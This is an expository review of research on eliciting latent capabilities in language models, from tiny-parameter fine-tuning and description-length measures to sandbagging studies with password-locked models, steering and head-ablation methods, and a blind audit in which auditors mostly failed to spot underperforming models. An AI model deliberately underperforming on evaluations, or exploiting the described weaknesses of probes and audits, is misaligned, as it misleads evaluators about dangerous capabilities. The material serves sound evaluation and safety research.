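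Random noise contains no information about mathematics, so any such information must come from selecting among the random changes. Choosing the best of 5,000 changes supplies at most about 12 bits, and choosing the best 50 supplies at most about 400. That is much too little to teach a model arithmetic, so this is strong evidence that the changes elicit an ability the model already had.

The gains from the search may be quite shallow. Gan and Isola split Qwen2.5-3B's improvement on GSM8K into two kinds. On 19.0% of the test questions, the original model already had the right number but wrote it in a format that the marking program rejected, and on another 12.3%, the original model was wrong and the vote was right. A large part of the gain from reinforcement learning with GRPO also came from formatting.

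### Whether random changes and constant vectors find the same states

Gröger and colleagues propose that a random weight change improves a model when it pushes the activations into a region where a shift adapter would also work. If so, random search should succeed more often when this region is larger. They measured the region's size by lengthening, shortening and rotating trained shift vectors and recording how often at least half of the gain remained. They then tried 300 random weight changes at each of several noise levels, rechecked the best 20, and counted a changed model as an expert if it gained at least 10 points on new questions.

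On average, 20% of the rechecked models were experts on GSM8K, but six of the 18 original models had none. The average for the nine behaviours was 1.3%, although shift adapters had learned all of them to some degree. Useful random changes are therefore much rarer for some capabilities than for others.

Region size helped predict where the search would succeed. The search found an expert for 17% of the combinations of model and behaviour with the largest regions and for none of those with the smallest. Over all 162 combinations, region size had a modest rank correlation of 0.27 with the share of experts.

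The two methods also overlap only partly. On GSM8K, the experts' changes to the activations had a median cosine of 0.23 with those of a trained shift adapter. Shift adapters trained to imitate the experts' answers recovered 48% of the experts' improvement, compared with 92% when the answers came from another shift adapter. A constant shift may explain about half of the improvement from the random changes on these problems, and the rest seems to depend on changes that vary with the input.

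## How many trained parameters and bits a capability costs

Gan and Isola's search could add at most a few hundred bits to a model, because all its information came from choosing among random changes. Ordinary training can add far more, but researchers can limit the amount by training very few parameters. If most of an improvement remains under this limit, the training probably supplied little of what the task requires.

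### Training parameters chosen at random

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measures how few parameters are enough. The researchers chose a small number of parameters at random and trained only those. They report the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the improvement from full fine-tuning that a smaller intervention achieves:

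gap recovered = (score with few parameters trained − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

If a model scores 40% before training, 80% after full fine-tuning and 60% with 50 trained parameters, those 50 parameters have recovered half the gap.

Training 10 to 100 random parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relation between the number of parameters and the gap recovered. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. For example, a logistic curve over the logarithm of the number of parameters that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000.

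Choosing the parameters in a single random draw adds no information about the task, whereas searching for the best ones would. Training therefore supplies only the new values, which hold at most 1,600 bits for 100 parameters at 16 bits each. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* finds that training a random subset of a model's weights is competitive with LoRA when both train a similar number of parameters, so random selection is not especially wasteful.

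These results are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer. The percentages also depend on how well full fine-tuning worked. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning did worse than methods that train far fewer parameters, and a small intervention can seem to recover the whole gap when the baseline is that weak.

### Thirteen parameters for school mathematics

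Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still. LoRA cannot become this small because its size depends on the width of the model. Even at rank 1, it trains about 3 million parameters on Llama 3 8B. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly W acts along each. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest directions, with r = 2 in the main experiments. Each P is a random r × r matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, while W, U, Σ, V and every P stay fixed. Several weight matrices can share the same trained numbers, and in the smallest version a single number adjusts every matrix in the model.

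Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 school mathematics problems in two ways. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model wrote four solutions to each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer. Training then made the rewarded solutions more likely. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce a given solution token by token. These are the accuracies in percent that the text reports:

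| Training method | Untrained | 13 parameters | 120 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 76 | 91 | 95 |
| Supervised training | 76 | 83 | 84 |

Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 4 points. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the paper gives two baselines. Its text puts the untrained model's accuracy at 76%, but a table puts it at 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. The table's score for 13 trained parameters is 91.8%, from a run on a harder set of training problems. The gain is about 15 points over the first baseline and less than 4 over the second. If 88.2% is also the right baseline for the first experiment, supervised training with 13 or 120 parameters made the model worse.

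This may reflect a different prompt or marking program rather than a simple mix-up of two models, since Morris and colleagues took the table's untrained and fully trained scores from an earlier study. The 3B model's baseline also seems to vary. In another experiment, the model reached about 70% after improving by more than 10 points, so it must have started below 60%, not at 76.0%. The 13 parameters may therefore have partly changed the format of the answer. Gan and Isola found that formatting accounted for much of the improvement from their random changes on the same benchmark.

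### Larger models need smaller updates

The results from training on harder problems are clearer because the gains are larger and the tests more varied. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across GSM8K and five harder mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Untrained | 13–16 parameters | 196–252 parameters | 392–504 parameters | 100,000–130,000 parameters | All weights |
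|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

On the 7B instruction-tuned model, training 13 parameters recovered 66% of the gap, and training 196 recovered 87%. On the 3B model, training 16 parameters recovered only 29%. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance on GSM8K. They suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks.

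Factors other than size also matter. The 7B model specialised in mathematics recovered only 29% of its gap with 196 parameters, although it was presumably at least as capable in mathematics as the general model. Unlike the other two, it is not listed as instruction-tuned, so it may have needed more training in how to present an answer.

Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models for the same performance. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues mention differences in architecture and pretraining as possible reasons, and cite work by Wu and colleagues (2025) suggesting that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

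If so, Qwen would still have had the capability before the 13 parameters were trained, but that capability would be narrower. The update might help Qwen use memorized solutions, while someone reading the score would credit it with a general ability to reason. Testing on problems written after Qwen's pretraining would help separate these explanations.

### Why rewards need fewer parameters than worked solutions

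Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the information each kind of training provides. A worked solution contains its author's wording, layout and choice of steps as well as the mathematics. Supervised training treats every token as equally important, so a very small update has to use its capacity on all of them. A reward contains at most one bit, indicating only whether the answer was correct. Differences in wording that don't affect correctness average out over many samples.

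With four solutions per problem and three passes through 7,500 problems, the model receives 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits. The 13 trained parameters store only 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, so nearly all the information in those rewards must be redundant or lost.

But this comparison changes both the training method and the source of the solutions, which come from the model itself in reinforcement learning and from someone else in supervised training. Li and Liu argue that a fair comparison would use supervised training on the model's own solutions, keeping only the correct ones. Morris and colleagues also note that supervised training may behave differently on a model's own output. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that 13 parameters are too few to imitate someone else's solutions well, but not that supervised training always needs more.

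### What a small number of parameters leaves open

The final update can contain at most 208 bits, whatever the training method. That is far too few to encode the rules of arithmetic, the meaning of English word problems and the habit of solving them in steps, so nearly all of this must have been in the frozen model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and that training changed only the style, for example by making the solutions longer.

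The argument is weaker for tasks that are easy to describe. An arbitrary key for a letter cipher is one of 26! possible keys and takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits, to specify. In principle, an update of 208 bits could hold two such keys, although pretraining could not have supplied either one. A small update therefore cannot add a large body of knowledge, but it could add a short rule or a single fact.

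Needing many trained parameters also doesn't prove that training added a capability. Supervised training on GSM8K worked best with at least a million parameters, while reinforcement learning came close to its best result with about a hundred. Both methods started from the same model, so its existing abilities cannot explain the difference.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of information. Morris and colleagues compared updates of equal size in bytes and found that 32-bit parameters worked better than 16-bit ones, even though there were half as many. The relevant quantity is the information each parameter stores, which is usually much less than its length in bits.

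*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures storage per trained parameter using random sequences, which a model can learn only by memorising them. A sequence starts to count as stored once training reduces its encoded length below 704 bits. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a LoRA stored 2.00 bits per trained parameter. The true capacity may be higher, because training was short and the largest dataset gave the highest reading.

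On Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured memorisation was zero for the largest dataset, even though training had reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had learned what random text looks like in general, but had not memorised any particular sequence well enough for the measure to detect it. Researchers who want to know what training added therefore have to separate what helps on new data from what helps only on the training examples.

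### Sending labels with a model that is still learning

Prequential coding offers a way to do this by treating learning as a data compression problem. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label given a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one given 93% takes about 0.1.

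After each label, both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The copies stay identical, so Alice never has to send any weights. The total cost is

L = −Σ log₂ p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i)

where p_(i−1) is the model after training on the first i − 1 labels. This total, the prequential code length, is small if the model learns to predict the labels early. Final accuracy doesn't reveal how early that happens.

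In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used this method to measure how well a model's activations encode a property. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with random ones. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a model, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. Both sides then train a probe on these tags and use it for the next portion. They repeat this with a new probe trained on all the tags sent so far, roughly doubling the training data each time.

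These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags (kilobits) | Code length: random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the first layer, the probe is only 5.6 points more accurate on the real tags, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The probe can learn both tasks, but it needs far more examples to memorise a random tag for every word. On the word embeddings, it is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the real tags still take fewer bits, which shows that they are easier to learn.

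Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their probes to get a clear difference between the two tasks. Voita and Titov found that the code length was stable across ten probe designs, so it did not require this tuning. A second method they tried, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, gave similar results.

The choice of measure can affect conclusions about the model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the second layer had higher selectivity than the first, which suggests that it represents parts of speech better. But the real tags take only 96 kilobits to encode using the first layer, compared with 115 using the second. The second layer's selectivity is higher partly because words are harder to recognise from it, whereas the code length for the real tags measures only how quickly a probe can learn them.

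### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues apply the same kind of coding to fine-tuning, where the question is how much a model learned from its training data. They define excess description length (EDL) as

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n · L_test

Here ℓ_i is the code length of the i-th label just before the model trains on it, n is the number of labels, and L_test is the final model's average code length per label on new examples. The sum is the total code length of the labels Alice sent while the model was learning. The subtracted term is the expected code length of the same number of new labels under the final model. The difference estimates how much useful information training put into the model.

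Suppose two models learn a yes-or-no task from eight labels. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits on new examples.

| Model | Cost of each label in order (bits) | Total | Minus 8 × 0.1 | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Models A and B had equal scores before training and equal scores after it. Model A needed only two labels to identify the task, as one would expect if it already had the capability, while model B had to learn from nearly all its examples.

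Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with the amount of training data. For the two models above, one can estimate this by stopping earlier and using the cost of the next label in place of the final test loss:

| Labels used for training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: EDL per label (bits) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Model B: EDL per label (bits) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

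In model A, later labels add almost nothing, so the average falls. In model B, the average rises for most of training. Donoway and colleagues take a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching.

They explain the rise with a task made up of many separate concepts, each of which the model learns from one example. At first, a new example helps with just one concept, and the model still fails most test questions. As it learns more concepts, it can answer more of the test. If there are 100 concepts and each saves 1 bit once learned, their formula gives an EDL of about 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179, and 0.10 after 1,000, when nearly every new example repeats a concept the model already knows.

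### Random labels, a decisive example and the format of answers

If the training labels are random and unrelated to the test labels, EDL should be zero. A random binary label takes 1 bit to encode before training, and a new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, so 1,000 labels give an EDL of 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The model may have memorised all 1,000 labels, but this doesn't help it predict new ones. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels of real tasks.

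EDL still counts arbitrary content that carries over to the test. In Gröger and colleagues' cipher, the key is arbitrary but stays the same in the test, so learning it lowers the test loss and adds to EDL. If each of the 26 letters takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, the whole key takes about 122 bits, which is a small total for something the model could not have known. But the concept formula predicts that EDL per example would rise until about the 47th example, which would correctly indicate teaching. For short rules, the change in EDL per example is therefore more informative than the total.

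In a different toy model, one example can be enough to identify the task. The expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" might be the number, a description of the question or another expression with the same value. A model that can give any of these needs only one example to determine which is wanted. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which predicts a different label. Encoding the first label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That label identifies the rule, so later labels take no more bits, and the first example contributes 3 bits of EDL.

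Donoway and colleagues add that a yes-or-no label can supply more than one bit about the rule, but this happens only when the less likely label comes up. If one of eight equally likely rules predicts YES and the others predict NO, a YES supplies 3 bits and identifies the rule. But a YES has only a one-in-eight chance, and a NO supplies just 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, and the average for a yes-or-no label can never exceed 1 bit.

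EDL can also be small because the new ability matters only for rare inputs. If training teaches a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs, it saves an average of 0.01 bits per example. A low EDL on a broad test is therefore weak evidence that training taught nothing new. Researchers who care about a rare kind of input have to test it separately.

The last toy model concerns format. Many tasks require a fixed form of answer, such as "The answer is 12", as well as the skill to find the number. A model usually learns the form from a few examples, so EDL per example starts high and then falls, as in elicitation. It may rise again when the model starts to learn the skill, so a researcher who stops early could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself. This would matter on GSM8K, where small updates may improve both the format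 and the mathematics.

### How reliable the measure is

The main weakness of EDL is that it depends on how the model is trained. A lower learning rate makes the loss fall more slowly, so the early labels take more bits to encode. Models A and B in the example could even be the same model trained at two learning rates. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as meaningful, because training methods differ in how efficiently they use data. But it means researchers can compare EDL between tasks or models only if they use the same training method, and they cannot tell from a single value whether training taught a capability or elicited it.

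EDL also varies with the sample of examples and their order, so a small experiment needs several runs. EDL can become negative if a model trains for too long and gets worse on new data. The definition covers only supervised training with fixed labels, so it does not apply directly to Morris and colleagues' reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions and they change during training.

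Donoway and colleagues tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and found the expected curves on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Small adapters started to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when the model already had the capability, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it did not.

The threshold for learning a new task is near the 2.00 bits per parameter that a LoRA stored in the memorisation test, so a new task may simply fill the adapter. The threshold for elicitation is at least 20 times lower than 2.00 bits per parameter, so storage space probably doesn't limit the adapter there. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the elicitation threshold open.

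*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, applies EDL to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. It finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

### Testing whether the untrained model could already succeed

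Li and Liu instead ask whether the behaviour was already within the untrained model's practical reach, and they count training as creation only if it was not. Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original model's probability of an answer y to a prompt x, and R is the reward, the best possible trained model has

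q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as the physics formula for systems that minimise their free energy, with the reward corresponding to negative energy. In this idealised case, training only multiplies the probabilities the original model already assigns.

Suppose the original model gives a correct solution 1% of the time and a wrong one 99% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 99.6%. Someone who saw only the scores might think the model had learned a new skill. If the probability had started at one in a billion, the same training would raise it only to about one in 45,000. In practice it would probably not rise at all, because the model would never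 produce the solution during training and so would never be rewarded for it.

Li and Liu call the first case tail reweighting and count it as elicitation, along with training that makes an already common behaviour more reliable. Creation becomes possible when a solution needs a long series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps can then make the solution reachable. If the original model has no practical chance of producing a behaviour, training needs new information from outside, such as examples written by people or by a stronger model.

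The most direct test is to sample the original model many times and check whether any of its solutions is correct. Li and Liu offer this as an argument and report no experiments.

TinyLoRA's training includes part of this test. GRPO compares the four solutions to a problem with each other, so the rewards are informative only if some solutions are correct and others are not. The untrained Qwen model must therefore have solved some of the problems some of the time. The result on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, is less clear. The untrained model scored 3.3%, equivalent to one problem, and training 13 parameters raised this to 16.0%. Morris and colleagues do not report whether the untrained model could have solved the additional problems in repeated attempts.

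### Where the two tests disagree

When a model states a fact only after a tiny adjustment, this looks like elicitation by EDL but like creation by repeated sampling. The cipher can produce the opposite disagreement. A model that knows only that it must replace the first letter can pass the sampling test by guessing, since it will choose the right replacement about once in 26 attempts and almost certainly at least once in 100. Yet its EDL per example would probably rise as it learned the key, which would suggest creation. Requiring the same attempt to be right for all 26 letters fixes the sampling test, because guessing will practically never achieve that. Without such a requirement, success in repeated sampling means little on multiple-choice questions and other tasks with few possible answers.

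Sampling requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer but no training. EDL requires labelled examples and access to the model's probabilities and weights. The results of both tests depend on the researcher's choice of budget or method as well as on the model.

To check such a test, researchers need cases where they know what the model had already learned. Donoway and colleagues created one by first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measuring EDL on a related task that the model would otherwise have had to learn from scratch. The earlier training reduced the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the shape expected for teaching to the one expected for elicitation. This is better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated tasks, because the main difference between the two conditions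 was whether the model already had the skill.

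## Models with a deliberately hidden capability

If a model still scores 40% on a test after fine-tuning, it may be incapable of more, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring out what it can do. Researchers can't tell which in an ordinary model because they don't know its true capability. Donoway and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching a model a skill before measuring it. Other researchers train a model to hide a skill it already has and keep a way to switch the skill back on. They then try to elicit the skill without the switch and compare the result with the true capability.

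Models with a deliberately hidden capability also serve as stand-ins for models that sandbag, meaning that they perform below their capability on an evaluation. A developer could train a model to sandbag to mislead auditors, or a model could come to do so without anyone intending it. In either case, evaluators might wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Password-locked models

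Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the most common design. A password-locked model performs a task well when the prompt contains a certain string and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. The success of an elicitation method is then

recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

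If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a method that reaches 60% has recovered 80% of the gap. The formula resembles the one for performance gap recovered, but it doesn't depend on how well someone did full fine-tuning.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. An instruction to act as a professional translator is a reasonable prompt for translating French words, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the capability. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. This definition leaves out skills that appear only after light fine-tuning, which many other researchers would also call latent.

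The team password-locked 7-billion-weight models on programming, competition mathematics, critiquing faulty code, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers from other sources, without using the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, much less than a complete program provides about the behaviour the model should produce.

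Using more demonstrations could not make up for their poor quality. Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their true capability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and they think this finding weakens the conclusions from such tests.

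Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training on either programming or mathematics helped with both, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the extent of this spread varied by subject. Training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative when no good demonstrations exist but someone can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model wrote random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, as Li and Liu's argument predicts.

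### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared elicitation methods on two kinds of model. One was an ordinary password-locked model. The other, called circuit-broken, was trained further so that its internal activations also changed when the password was missing.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability in both kinds of model, while steering vectors failed. For programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods tended to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

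Their negative result for steering may reflect how they found the vectors more than a general limit of changing activations. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, extracted steering vectors usually failed where trained constant vectors succeeded.

### Setting a value instead of adding one

Instead of adding a steering vector to the activation, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set it to a fixed position along one direction:

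h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

Here v is a steering vector of length 1 that points from underperformance towards normal performance. The activation's position along v is h · v, and t is the average position during normal performance. The activation's position along v becomes t, whatever it was before.

In a locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position was −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Removing the direction altogether moves the position only 29% of the way, to 0, and recovered about a third of the gap on average. A steering vector that is slightly too weak could therefore have almost no effect, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability.

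Le and colleagues changed the activations in the five layers that brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the unlocked ones. The table shows the range of average recovery across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, tested on school science questions.

| Method | Lowest recovery (%) | Highest recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the position to t | 94 | 101 |
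| Fine-tuning | 90 | 103 |
| Setting the position to 0 | 6 | 101 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 0 | 3 |
| Same change along a random direction | 0 | 1 |

The method sets the same position for every question, so it does not supply the answers. It also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third. On programming, it recovered 92–105% of the gap in three models specialised in code and 39% in a general model, whose unlocked programming performance also got worse.

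The earlier conclusion that intervening on activations fails was therefore too broad. It is less clear whether setting a value makes the difference, because the comparison of eleven models doesn't include an ordinary steering vector applied to the same five layers with enough strength to cross the threshold. The choice of layers also matters. In a locked Llama-3-8B, intervening on the chosen layers recovered 100% of the gap, compared with 74% for five random layers and 45% for the full range of candidate layers.

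A more serious limitation is that the method needs examples of the model performing normally, and Le and colleagues used the password to get them. Two to five pairs of examples are enough, but a real evaluator would have none. In a small test that estimated the direction without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

Directions found on school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge about hazardous biology, so the direction does not depend much on the subject. But a direction found by instructing a model to underperform recovered about 0% of the hidden capability in models trained to underperform. An evaluator therefore can't undo trained sandbagging with a direction found by asking a model to answer badly.

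The method is also limited on circuit-broken models. On those built by Le and colleagues, it recovered −11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On the one released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it seemed to recover 89% when the researchers compared the model's scores for the answer letters. But the model often wrote incoherent text, and recovery was only 35% when the researchers counted only coherent correct answers, so scores for answer letters can overstate what a model can write.

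### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for changes in how a model's attention heads work together when it is told to underperform. They gave four models 400 questions, first telling each model to answer honestly and then telling it to underperform. Under each instruction, they recorded every head's output, linked heads whose outputs varied together, and grouped heads that had many links to one another.

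Heads had fewer links within their groups when the model was underperforming, across all four models and all four grouping methods. The share of possible links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest instruction changed it by at most 0.24 points.

The researchers then set the output of the heads that had lost the most links to zero at the last token of the prompt. On MMLU, this raised the underperforming Mistral-24B from 24% to 53% and Qwen3-32B from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of random heads gave scores of 22% and 27%. Switching off heads cannot add knowledge, so this is good evidence that the models already had the answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because a separate test of Mistral-24B on all 13,228 MMLU questions found gains of only 12 to 18 points.

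For password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues avoided the need for the password. As a substitute for normal performance, they used a run in which they had already written the start of the model's answer, a phrase that commits it to answering correctly. This technique is called prefilling. They also trained a few parameters in each selected head on correct demonstrations. These are the accuracies, in percent, on Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*:

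| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
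| Training the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Training the selected heads beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models, but two simple prompting techniques did about as well as head training or better. Head training had its clearest advantage on the instruction-tuned circuit-broken model.

The number of demonstrations probably explains much of the difference between these low fine-tuning scores and the 90–103% recovery in the other study. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main experiments on models told to underperform, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. With sixteen demonstrations, full fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B to 73.8% on MMLU, compared with 71.5% for training the selected heads.

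### A blind audit of five models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, which an auditor would have to find out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could do this, in a contest run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a password was present. The other team had to identify those two without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained.

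In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply linear probes. In the second, they had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. They had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training (%) | Estimate after training (%) |
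|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Underperformed on one computer-security test | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small open model | 95 | 95 |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The scoring rule probably made their estimates more extreme, but they were also wrong about which models were more suspicious.

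Reading transcripts misled the investigators because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary smaller model. They also saw signs of sandbagging in Yew, a copy of their trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected Yew to be more capable than it was, so its genuine failures looked deliberate.

Prompting was equally unreliable. The auditors looked for prompts that raised a model's score more than they should, but harmless models sometimes improved as much as sandbagging ones, even when the prompt was unrelated text such as Bible verses. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the auditors had identified one of two sandbagging models from its transcripts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

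### What the probes and the training found

The auditors trained their probes on activations from a model that was pretending to be an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and later analysis showed lower scores when the password was present. The probe results were the most informative of the first phase, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them.

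They had reasons for caution. The probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak. On Oak, they did not give higher scores when the model was underperforming than when it was unlocked. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied set. A probe's score means little without a baseline, and an auditor cannot be sure that a suspect model is behaving normally in the conversations used as the baseline.

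Training was more effective. The auditors fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and measured how much the model improved on the rest of that test. Cedar improved so much that the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to try this on the security test where Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, and Oak's score rose by 35 points.

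The password raises Oak's score on that test by only 13 points, so the hidden capability cannot account for the whole rise. The rest might come from training that taught the model something new or corrected ordinary weaknesses in how it approaches such tasks. Harmless models improved too, with Baobab gaining 10 points on graduate-level science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the demonstration game. An improvement after training is therefore not enough to show that a model was sandbagging.

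The audit also qualifies the earlier finding that training on one task unlocks performance on others. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the security test by 17 points. Oak underperformed on only one test, and training it on other tests had almost no effect on that one. An evaluator who has good demonstrations only for harmless tasks could miss a model that underperforms selectively. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, did not improve any model's performance.

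After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weights. The best score at any noise level averaged 1.09 times the original where models were underperforming and 1.04 times elsewhere. This difference was too small and inconsistent to identify the underperforming models. Gan and Isola's results also suggest that improvement under noise is an unreliable sign of deliberate underperformance, since random changes can improve models that nobody has trained to underperform.

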